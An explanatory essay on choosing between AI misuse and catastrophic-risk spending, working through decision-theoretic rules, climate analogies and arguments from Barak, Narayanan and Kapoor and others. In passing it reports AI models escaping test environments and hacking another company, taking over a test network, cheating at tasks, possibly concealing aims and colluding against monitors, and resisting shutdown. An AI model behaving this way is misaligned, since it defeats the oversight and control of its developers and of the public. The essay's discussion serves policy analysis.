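*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes a first step that nearly all decision theorists accept, which is to discard any plan if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A plan with losses of 70 and 800 would be discarded, because the split loses less in both states. None of the three plans in the table can be discarded by this rule, and there is no single best way to choose among the plans that remain.

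### Three rules, three choices

If p is the probability that the threat is real, the expected losses are

misuse: 20 + 980p

split: 60 + 700p

catastrophe: 220 + 480p

At a probability of 5%, these come to 69, 95 and 244, so expected value favours putting all effort into misuse. The misuse plan and the split tie when 280p = 40, at about 14%. The split and the catastrophe plan tie when 220p = 160, at about 73%. Someone who puts the probability at 0.1% would therefore spend everything on misuse, someone at 25% would split the budget, and only someone above 73% would spend everything on catastrophe. People whose estimates differ widely can still agree on the budget if those estimates fall between the same thresholds.

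Maximin chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss, whatever the value of p. The worst-case loss is 1,000 if all effort goes to misuse, 760 if effort is split and 700 if it all goes to catastrophe, so maximin chooses the last option.

Minimax regret compares plans by their regret, which is a plan's loss in a given state minus the smallest loss any plan would have in that state. If the threat is not real, the smallest loss is 20, so the regrets are zero for the misuse plan, 40 for the split and 200 for the catastrophe plan. If the threat is real, the smallest loss is 700, so the regrets are 300, 60 and zero.

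| Plan | Expected loss at 5% | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All effort on misuse | **69** | 1,000 | 300 |
| All effort on catastrophe | 244 | **700** | 200 |
| Split | 95 | 760 | **60** |

The split has the smallest greatest regret. Each rule has picked a different plan, although all three rules started from the same six losses.

A fourth approach treats the states as equally likely because there is no reason to favour one. This sets p at 50%, and the rule favours the split, with an expected loss of 410. But the result depends on how the analyst lists the states. If the analyst divides "the threat is real" into an engineered germ, an escaped AI system and an attack on the power grid, with the same losses for each, three of the four states are catastrophic. That raises p to 75%, and the rule then favours putting all effort into catastrophic risk.

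### What maximin and minimax regret leave out

Maximin ignores how unlikely the worst case is. It would pick the catastrophe plan even if the threat had one chance in a billion of being real. It can also let a trivial difference decide the choice. Suppose the losses from a real catastrophe were 1,000 under the misuse plan, 999 under the catastrophe plan and 999.5 under the split. Maximin would still pick the catastrophe plan, accepting 200 in extra losses if the threat is not real to save 1 if it is. Minimax regret would pick the misuse plan. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a main reason why planners of power supplies and flood defences prefer to use regret.

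They also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely states and three options, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when they minimised the worst cost and 0.329 when they minimised the greatest regret. Minimising expected cost would have given 0.325, so minimax regret did almost as well without using the probabilities. However, the test favours minimax regret, because a rule that treats all states alike should do well when they are equally likely. In the agency's table at 5%, minimax regret picks a plan whose expected loss is 38% higher than that of the best plan.

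The known fault of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the ranking of the old ones. Suppose someone proposes an emergency programme that would lose 400 if the threat is not real and 500 if it is. The smallest possible loss if the threat is real falls from 700 to 500, so every other plan's regret in that state rises by 200. The greatest regrets become 500 for the misuse plan, 260 for the split, 200 for the catastrophe plan and 380 for the emergency programme. The rule now picks the catastrophe plan, even though the losses from the original three plans have not changed and nobody will adopt the new one.

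This leaves the rule open to manipulation. An official who wants more money for catastrophes could propose the emergency programme knowing that the agency will reject it. This works only if the added option beats all the existing ones in at least one state, because otherwise their regrets don't change. The emergency programme matters because it shows that the agency could have done much better against a real threat. An agency that expects an inquiry afterwards may reasonably care about that, but one that only wants to reduce losses has no reason to.

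Leaving out probabilities also gives more influence to whoever chooses the scenarios. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner sets a single quantity, such as the share of a budget, at most two scenarios determine the answer under either rule. Suppose the analyst adds a worse catastrophe to the original table, with losses of 3,000 under the misuse plan, 2,000 under the catastrophe plan and 2,600 under the split. The split's greatest regret rises to 600, and minimax regret now selects the catastrophe plan, even though nobody has estimated how likely the added catastrophe is.

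Minimax regret gives a reason for splitting that expected value does not. Manski shows this for a planner who can divide people between two treatments. In the agency's case, suppose that a share x of the budget goes to catastrophic risk and that losses change in proportion, so the loss is 20 + 200x if the threat is not real and 1,000 − 300x if it is. The regrets are then 200x and 300(1 − x), which are equal at x = 0.6. The rule therefore puts 60% of the money into catastrophic risk, and the greatest regret is 120. Expected value would put everything into misuse if the probability of the threat were below 40% and everything into catastrophic risk if it were above. An official could justify a split under minimax regret simply by worrying about both kinds of mistake, but would need evidence of diminishing returns to justify one under expected value.

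### Using the worst probability in a range

The agency may have a range of probabilities rather than one agreed value or none, for example because forecasters disagree or the evidence allows several values. Under the cautious rule for ranges, the agency calculates each plan's expected loss at the probability in the range that is worst for that plan, then picks the plan with the smallest result. With a range from 0.1% to 25%, all three plans do worst at 25%, where the expected loss is 265 for the misuse plan, 340 for the catastrophe plan and 235 for the split. The agency therefore picks the split.

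Here the cautious rule amounts to calculating expected value with the most worried forecaster's probability. The sceptics' 0.1% doesn't affect the choice, which would be the same if they said one in a billion. If the top of the range fell from 25% to 10%, the rule would favour misuse instead. An agency that adopts the rule needs a good reason for where it sets the top of the range, because otherwise one alarmed expert could determine the budget.

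*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that, unlike the regret rule, this rule does not change its ranking of the existing options when another is added. The emergency programme would come last, with an expected loss of 425 at its worst probability. The rule becomes more cautious as the range widens, and it is the same as maximin if the range runs from zero to 100%. Anderson and Zachary also allow planners to specify the range without numbers, by saying only that an extreme scenario is less likely than a milder one, which officials may find easier to agree on.

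### The precautionary principle

In public debate, people usually defend caution about unknown probabilities by appealing to the precautionary principle. According to *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), its strongest version puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who has long criticised this version, argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that it forbids every possible step, including doing nothing, because there are risks on all sides. If the agency moves money from hospital cybersecurity to epidemic preparation, it creates a risk for patients, and if it refuses, it leaves the risk of an epidemic.

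A narrower version of the precautionary principle applies only to catastrophes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports it partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and partly because politicians may delay precautions that have immediate costs and much later benefits. Both reasons concern mistakes in ordinary decision-making, so they would support precaution even if the agency knew the probabilities.

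The argument from unknown probabilities goes back to the philosopher John Rawls. He thought maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, made sense when the chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend precaution about climate change, adding that the threat must be realistic. In one of his examples, one option brings either $100 or being shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any probabilities, it seems sensible to give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot.

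Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but thought it could be attractive in some circumstances, including when nobody can assign probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defends the rule under that condition and applies the argument to AI. A common objection is that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, since nobody would otherwise give up large gains to avoid a minute chance of disaster. Sunstein replies that this assumes the chance is known to be minute, so the objection fails when there is no basis for a probability.

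Sunstein gives more weight to what precaution sacrifices. He argues that Rawls's second condition rarely holds in politics. Eliminating the worst cases from AI, for example, would also sacrifice large gains in health, safety and income. A society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability could also spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for ordinary disasters with a 90% chance of happening. Sunstein therefore recommends asking how much worse the worst case is under one option than under another, and what the agency would lose by avoiding it. The agency may be able to answer both questions even when it cannot estimate the probability of the worst case.

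In the agency's table, moving from the misuse plan to the split improves the worst case by 240 but worsens the result by 40 if the threat is not real. Moving from the split to the catastrophe plan improves the worst case by another 60 but worsens the result by a further 160 if the threat is not real. Sunstein's test clearly favours the first move. It favours the second only if those last 60 matter far more than the others, for instance because they decide whether a society recovers. Maximin recommends both moves whether or not the last 60 matter more.

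Sunstein also accepts that regulators rarely have no basis for a probability and can usually give at least a range. If the range is narrow enough, they may not need a special rule. For example, a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting even at the low end of the range. An agency that accepts a range for the probability of AI catastrophe, such as 0.1% to 25%, can no longer rely on the defence of maximin, which assumes there is no basis for a probability. The cautious rule for ranges suits it better.

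### Partial membership in the state space

The rules described so far either include a state or exclude it. An official who doubts that an AI system could escape control must either leave that state out or count it as fully as fraud. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose giving each state s a degree of membership μ(s) between zero, for impossible, and one, for full membership. Unlike probabilities, these degrees do not have to add up to one, so an analyst can raise one state's degree without lowering the others.

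The analyst then multiplies each regret by the state's degree of membership and picks the plan whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Suppose "not real" has a degree of one and "real" has a degree of 0.1. The regret of the misuse plan falls from 300 to 30, while the split's largest regret is 40, so the analyst picks the misuse plan. If the degree of "real" were above about 0.13, the analyst would pick the split.

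A similar weighting does not work for maximin. If the analyst measures outcomes as positive welfare, a state with a degree of zero has a weighted welfare of zero, lower than any other state's. This impossible state becomes the worst case under every plan, so all plans tie. Dominitz and Manski therefore recommend the weighting only for regret and expected welfare. With expected welfare and a finite list of states, the weighting gives the same choices as ordinary probabilities once the analyst rescales the degrees to add up to one.

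They also add a state for everything nobody has listed. The analyst cannot know how each plan would perform in it, but may be willing to put limits on the difference between two plans. Suppose the agency is choosing only between the misuse plan and the split, and gives "not real" a degree of 0.95 and "real" a degree of 0.05. In the listed states, the misuse plan is better by 26 on the weighted sum. The agency gives the unlisted state a degree of 0.05 and believes the split would save between 100 and 2,000 more than the misuse plan there, because general preparations such as emergency hospitals help against many surprises.

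Weighted expected welfare ranks precaution first only if even the smallest possible saving is large enough. Here the smallest saving contributes 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than 26, while the largest contributes 0.05 × 2,000 = 100, which is more, so the rule gives no ranking. If the smallest saving were 600, it would contribute 30, and the rule would rank the split first.

Weighted minimax regret favours the split, because the split's greatest weighted regret is 0.95 × 40 = 38, while the misuse plan's weighted regret in the unlisted state is 100. In general, the rule favours the safer plan when the most that plan could save in the unlisted state, multiplied by that state's degree of membership, exceeds the plan's own greatest weighted regret.

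The result depends on limits that describe an unknown state, and an advocate of precaution can always raise the upper limit. Surprises could also go the other way, since research meant to prevent an epidemic might cause one. If the split could turn out to be 3,000 worse than the misuse plan in the unlisted state, its weighted regret there would be 150, and the rule would choose the misuse plan again. Dominitz and Manski do not yet know whether officials can give meaningful degrees of membership, and plan to study this. An official asked for the degree of membership of an AI catastrophe may well answer with a probability.

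### Testing plans over many futures

Robust decision making relies less on a final formula. Analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They also choose signposts, which are observable signs that a dangerous future is approaching, and decide in advance what to do when one appears.

The misuse plan fails if the threat is real, so the agency could start with that plan and switch to the split if, say, independent testers showed that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Suppose that switching in time limits the loss from a real catastrophe to 780, that the warning sign appears in time in 80% of such cases, and that a false alarm raises the loss from 20 to 60 when there is no threat. If false alarms occur in 10% of the cases without a threat and the chance that the threat is real is 5%, the expected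 loss is 64, compared with 69 for the misuse plan and 95 for the split. If false alarms occur in more than about 23% of those cases, the agency would do better to ignore the warning sign. If the chance of a real threat is only 1%, that limit falls to about 4%. The worst loss is still 1,000, because the warning sign may come too late.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this approach to AI companies' safety policies. The companies' thresholds for adding safeguards are mostly internal and cover one hazard at a time, so they do not provide for a model that escapes but fails to improve itself, or for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. Mengesha proposes a public registry of such scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them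 act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act.

As Mengesha acknowledges, badly chosen triggers can raise false alarms, which weaken trust and create pressure to relax the standards, or miss signs and let harm build up. Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits their freedom to respond to competitors. The registry would at least let the agency see whether two organisations were each relying on the other to act first.

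### A climate study with 100 models

Climate economists have applied these ideas on a large scale. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of the climate and the economy by combining published components. These included five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models and five estimates of the damage from warming.

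For each model, they calculated the path of emission cuts that would be best if that model were true. They then calculated the regret of each of the 100 paths in each of the 100 models. Within a model, they averaged over ordinary uncertainties that had agreed probabilities. They used minimax regret only for the choice between models, where there were no agreed probabilities.

The path that minimised the maximum regret cut net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. About 80% of the candidate paths took longer. Peak warming under the chosen path averaged 2.2°C and ranged from 1.8°C to 2.6°C across the models, whereas it reached 5°C across all combinations of paths and models. When the researchers instead gave each model equal probability and maximised average welfare, emissions reached zero nearly 30 years later.

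They attribute the faster cuts to an imbalance in regret. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the maximum regret was 15 times as large. The highest regrets came mostly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so the case for fast cuts depends heavily on taking those models seriously.

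Concern about the worst case cannot explain the whole 30-year gap. Rennels and colleagues also picked the path with the smallest average regret, and it too reached zero in 2050. But if every model counts equally and welfare is measured the same way, minimising average regret should give the same answer as maximising average welfare, because the best possible result in each model is fixed. Anderson and Zachary note this equivalence. Some of the gap may come from how the researchers measured regret, or from choosing one path out of 100 candidates and the other from all possible paths.

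The study largely avoids the problem of added options because it compares each path with the best one for that model, not just with the other candidates. Its results still depend on which models are included. It leaves out climate tipping points, includes few estimates of the cost of cutting emissions, and assumes that governments never change course as they learn. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reviews similar work and judges that maximin is often too conservative for climate policy and that minimax regret is less so.

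A comparable study of AI would need estimates of what each policy achieves in each possible future, but not a probability of catastrophe. Climate researchers can link emissions to temperature, and temperature to damage, with several competing models for each step. AI researchers would need competing models of how fast AI abilities grow, how attackers and defenders use them, whether a system could escape control, and how much harm would follow. They would also need to estimate how much a given amount of spending changes each of these, and what society loses if it slows AI down unnecessarily. The cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues could provide some of what is needed for misuse. For loss of control, researchers have mostly described scenarios without estimating how much harm any safeguard would prevent.

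Smaller tests can begin without an agreed probability. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) checked the published policies of five Western Australian universities against 15 scenarios involving increasingly capable AI. In each of the 75 cases, Poudyal looked for the point where the policies no longer led to an accountable response. A government could test its emergency plans the same way and learn which ones fail, though not how much it would lose when they do.

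A full AI study should also let policies change over time, since AI abilities may change greatly within a single budget period. It should take its models from sceptics as well as from people who expect catastrophe. Otherwise whoever compiled the list of models could decide the result by choosing what to include, as the analyst did by adding the worse catastrophe to the agency's table.

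## The case for dealing with bad actors first

Many people would settle the agency's choice without any of these decision rules. Criminals already use AI to defraud people, break into computers and make images of child abuse, so the agency should deal with them before it prepares for a catastrophe that may never come. Different people have defended different parts of this argument. In its strongest form it has five premises:

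1. The harm is real and has victims. The British government relied on this in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a team to study criminal misuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.
2. People can test defences against misuse and correct them. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, applies a similar standard to limits on AI. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak wants them "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks".
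3. A government that restricts what people may do needs evidence it can defend openly. Narayanan and Kapoor base their objection to probabilities of extinction on this principle.
4. Many routes to catastrophe pass through a person who misuses technology. Franzen thinks people are much more likely to send AI on destructive missions than AI is to exterminate humanity deliberately.
5. Attention is limited. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*. The near-term security risks it listed included cyberattacks and terrorist content.

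Someone can accept one premise of this argument without concluding that bad actors should be dealt with first. Barak also wants more research on controlling advanced AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry at least as much about inequality and lost jobs as about criminals.

### Which present harms come first?

People who complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harm often mean harm that involves no bad actor. Ethan Mollick told Mills in November 2026 that "obviously we should worry" about an apocalypse, but that there were a thousand other things to worry about that were already going to happen. His examples were jobs, damage to schools and missed chances to improve health care. An agency that acted on this complaint might pay employers to use AI alongside their workers instead of replacing them, which would not stop fraudsters.

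Dealing with bad actors can also conflict with addressing other present harms. When the British institute took on criminal misuse, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, in The Independent, reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that bias had been dropped from the British institute's remit. A person rejected by a biased hiring system is also a present victim, so the existence of victims does not by itself put misuse ahead of other present harms.

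The United States made a similar change in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed its renamed AI institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic with AI, so "demonstrable" must mean that testers can demonstrate a dangerous ability. By that standard, loss of control is becoming demonstrable too. OpenAI's models showed part of the necessary ability in August 2026, when they escaped a test environment and hacked into another company.

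### Whether real victims settle the matter

The records prove that misuse has victims. But money the agency spends next year helps people whom criminals would otherwise rob later, not those they robbed this year. Nobody can name these future victims yet, just as nobody can name the people who would die in an epidemic.

The hospital programme saves 20 lives, and the epidemic programme lowers the chance of a million deaths by one in 50,000. In a country of 60 million people who all face the same danger, each programme lowers everyone's chance of dying by one in 3 million, so a citizen who cared only about staying alive would have no reason to prefer either. Someone could reasonably prefer the hospital programme because it is nearly certain to save somebody, while the epidemic programme will probably save nobody. But they would then have to explain why near-certainty matters more than the number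 of lives the agency can expect to save.

A better reason to prefer the hospital programme is that the estimate of 20 lives is more trustworthy than the one-in-50,000 figure. That depends on whether anyone can check the two programmes, which is the subject of the second premise.

### Learning from failures

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 frauds a year against a bank and 50 succeed. The bank adds a security check, and the next year only 25 of 1,000 succeed. A fall that large would rarely happen by chance, so the bank has good evidence within a year that the check works, provided the criminals haven't moved to another bank. If terrorists tried to release an engineered germ once every ten years, it would take 10,000 years to observe 1,000 attempts.

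However, the agency can test parts of a defence against a germ without waiting for an attack. It can send suppliers of synthetic DNA orders that resemble a dangerous sequence and count how many they refuse, or time how long a laboratory takes to identify an unfamiliar virus. The agency can learn from these tests which defences fail, but not how many attacks will come. The premise therefore favours testable measures, including some preparations for catastrophe.

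Barak wants narrow limits because a precaution against one danger can increase another. Restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted companies might keep it from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power in a few hands. Barak would rather keep releasing advanced models widely, with strong monitoring, and learn from what happens. A North Korean intelligence officer has little reason not to try a dangerous request if the model will simply refuse it, but trying becomes dangerous if the officer expects the company to detect the attempt and uncover the whole plan.

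In cybersecurity, Barak expects AI eventually to help defenders more than attackers. Cheap programming would let companies fix old mistakes in their code as well as add new features, and a small hospital could afford an AI system that installs security updates and watches its network day and night. Attackers may still gain in the short run because they may adopt the tools sooner. Barak is less sure whether attackers or defenders have the advantage with biological weapons, and thinks that models which refuse dangerous questions mainly give people time to build other defences.

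Learning from failure works only if society survives the failures and notices them. Barak believes that present AI models usually fail in ways related to their assigned task, such as cheating at it or misreading it, and do not pretend to do it while secretly pursuing another goal. If that is right, developers can use one model to monitor another. If models began to conceal their aims and collude, good test results could reflect either safety or successful deception. Barak accepts that this might happen as models become more capable, and recommends monitoring them throughout training so that developers notice it early. The case for putting measurable risks first therefore depends on continuing to look for a risk that is still hard to measure.

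### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor develop the premise about public evidence in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider a government measure more extraordinary if it acts on harms that people expect but have not shown, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

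They are especially wary of nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Limits on nuclear weapons were costly but somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck. The main techniques are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

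Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, they propose using AI to search for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying experts who report them. For biological attacks, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI. Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also recommends more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers.

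The principle that restrictions need public evidence does not give misuse priority over catastrophe. A ban on releasing models openly restricts the same researchers and companies whether it is meant to stop fraudsters or prevent an AI takeover. Preparing for an epidemic restricts almost nobody, so an agency that fully accepted the principle could still spend most of its budget on catastrophic risks. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also allows laws against present harms such as deepfakes, for which lawmakers have evidence.

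Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asked whether such policies should also have to help if the risk is high. Some resilience measures might fail that test. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing AI models openly spreads the means of defence but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend supporting such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

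Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have underinvested in resilience. Building resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and companies to act together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company. An official who rejects a restriction because resilience would work better therefore has to make sure that somebody funds resilience. Otherwise the public gets neither, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that governments that fail to invest may have to adopt harsher measures later.

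### Catastrophes with and without a bad actor

The fourth premise is true of several of the most feared catastrophes. In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, 80,000 Hours describes how a state, a group or one person might use AI to make new weapons, and considers engineered germs the most worrying. It considers even the worst cyberattack unlikely to end humanity by itself, but an attacker might steal the information needed to make a biological weapon or trigger the launch of nuclear weapons. It cites a 2023 survey in which 73% of the AI researchers who answered the question were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools.

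But if a catastrophe could come through a bad actor, that is a reason to stop that particular actor, who is usually not a fraudster. According to the same guide, states are more likely than terrorists to obtain AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction. A better system for blocking scam payments would do nothing to stop either. The main weakness in the combined argument is that few programmes are supported by all three premises. The premises about victims and testing favour work against fraud and hacking, while the premise about routes to catastrophe favours work against engineered germs.

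Some catastrophes involve no malicious user. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the main defences against these are the same as those against misuse, such as secure infrastructure, because they protect the target whoever attacks it. This is partly right, since a well-defended computer resists both criminals and runaway AI systems. But other defences against misuse, such as checking customers' identities or threatening criminals with prison, work only on people.

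| Route to catastrophe | Would defences against misuse help? |
|---|---|
| Terrorists make a germ with AI | Yes, through DNA screening, controls on materials and vaccines |
| A hostile state uses AI to attack power grids | Yes, if the grids are secure or have backups |
| An AI system breaks into other computers without a malicious user | Partly: secure computers would resist it, but there is nobody to deter |
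| An AI system inside a company tampers with the training of its successor | Hardly, because it already has access |
| Rulers use AI to take permanent control of their own country | Only if the rulers do not control the defences |
| Many smaller harms combine until society breaks down | Partly, by reducing some of the harms |

The same AI ability can also belong in more than one row. Press coverage treated Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to take over one of the AI Security Institute's test networks, as a hacking tool. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argued that policymakers should instead view it as a loss-of-control issue. Barak considers the last row the most likely if the arrival of very advanced AI goes badly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from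 existing AI can make other existential risks worse, which supports working on present problems in general, not only crime.

An advocate of dealing with bad actors first could still defend the premise by counting every careless developer and regulator as a bad actor. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar argument, that society can prevent AI catastrophes by dealing with ordinary human failings and so needs little research on superintelligence. They object that almost any harm from technology involves some human failing. The claim is then true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do, and finding out which failings matter may require the research that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

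Narayanan and Kapoor's more direct reason for giving loss of control less attention is that they consider it "speculative", meaning that the risk might turn out to be zero once people know more. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of striking the Earth in 2032, until further observations resolved the uncertainty. They think organisations would notice a dangerously literal-minded AI system long before trusting it with anything important, because it would first fail at simpler jobs. A system that behaved well until it gained power would pass those early trials, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect it, partly with the help of AI.

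The asteroid YR4 is a good argument for research, but not for waiting. A 2% chance of impact justified observing it with telescopes immediately. If the observations had been inconclusive, governments would have had to consider preparing while the risk was still speculative.

Even if misuse defences reduce the risk of both kinds of catastrophe, they become less adequate on their own as they succeed, because loss of control makes up a larger share of the remaining risk. Suppose the total risk is 1%, with 0.6 percentage points from bad actors and 0.4 from loss of control. If the defences remove half of the first part and a quarter of the second, 0.3 points of each remain, and the share from loss of control rises from two-fifths to half.

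### Does one worry crowd out another?

Many writers support the premise about attention. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, writes that a constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) titled an article *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. If they are right, we might expect people who hear more about extinction to care less about present harms.

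*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second recruited equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Some participants read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's benefits or immediate harms, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

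The headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the rating of its ability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, a small and uncertain difference. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction.

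The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, but they are a mild test of it. Five headlines are a much weaker influence than months of news, and a person can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them. The immediate harms in the experiments were mainly bias, misinformation and lost jobs, so the results are more relevant to Mollick's complaint than to the case for putting criminals first.

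Later evidence is more limited. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, reported that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs and poor mental health, whereas messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action. Franzen cites a poll of about 2,300 people, dated 9 September 2026, in which 64% thought AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually and 80% expected extensive job losses within ten years. People can clearly hold both worries, but without an earlier figure for jobs, the poll cannot show whether one weakened the other. Critics have also accused the polling firm of asking leading questions about AI.

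None of this measures what governments do with their time and money. A voter can worry about both dangers at once, but a committee can't use the same hour to work on two bills. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered fraud, bias and lost jobs. These cases show that talk of catastrophe did not stop governments from acting on present harms, but not how much more governments would have done without it. Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so readers may want independent confirmation.

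*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still describes the matter as contested and does not settle the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The British institute is one clear case of an official body narrowing its attention, but in that case work on crime and national security displaced work on bias. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, even the Lords committee, which judged a catastrophe improbable within three years, a period that ends in early 2027, considered it crucial to monitor the next generation of AI.

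### Order, share and burden of proof

If all five premises hold, the agency should start with cheap, tested measures against crimes that are already happening, because each month of delay adds victims. But the premises don't require it to finish dealing with bad actors before starting on anything else, which would never happen because crime does not end. Some preparations for catastrophic risks also take years. If a vaccine programme needs five years and the danger may arrive in six, a two-year delay could make the vaccine too late.

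The premises do not determine what share of the budget should go to misuse. They do not specify how much harm the last million pounds spent on fraud prevents, and the harm prevented per million should fall as the agency runs out of cheap, effective measures. An agency could deal with misuse first and still give it the smaller share of the budget.

The argument is strongest as a rule about the burden of proof. Officials who want to forbid people from building or releasing an AI system should have to justify the ban with evidence they can defend in public, and they will usually find such evidence more easily for a kind of crime that has already occurred than for a kind of catastrophe that never has. The same rule applies to restrictions justified as fighting crime. It does not help to choose between two programmes that restrict nobody. In that case, advocates of each should have to show what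 the money would achieve.

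## The case that tail risks are neglected

An official who fights fraud can often see within a year whether the work is succeeding, but one who prepares for an epidemic with a 1% yearly chance of starting may not find out in a whole career. Over eight years in office, the chance that no such epidemic starts is about 92% if the official does nothing and 96% if preparations halve the risk, so officials who prepare will usually leave with the same record as those who don't.

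People who think governments neglect tail risks point first to this lack of feedback. They add that officials get little credit for preventing disasters, and that the benefits of prevention are shared by everyone, including people not yet born. They also argue that most people judge danger by what they can recall, and that analysts favour what they can count. If they are right, ordinary politics will put too little money into preventing rare catastrophes, and the agency should correct for that.

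### The tragedy of the uncommons

The law professor Jonathan Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, called this problem the "tragedy of the uncommons". The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a pasture or a fishery each take too much and ruin it. Shrinking catches and rising prices usually warn people of overuse, and they often agree on limits in time. A rare catastrophe may come without such warnings and leave no time to adapt.

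*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) gives three reasons why people neglect tail risks: they have no example to recall, very large death tolls numb them, and the law does too little to deter those responsible. A company that killed a million people could not pay the damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

National governments have too little reason to pay for prevention that protects the whole world. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if a $10 billion programme produced $100 billion in benefits spread equally across the world, Americans would receive only about $4 billion. A US government that counted only the benefits to its own citizens would reject the programme.

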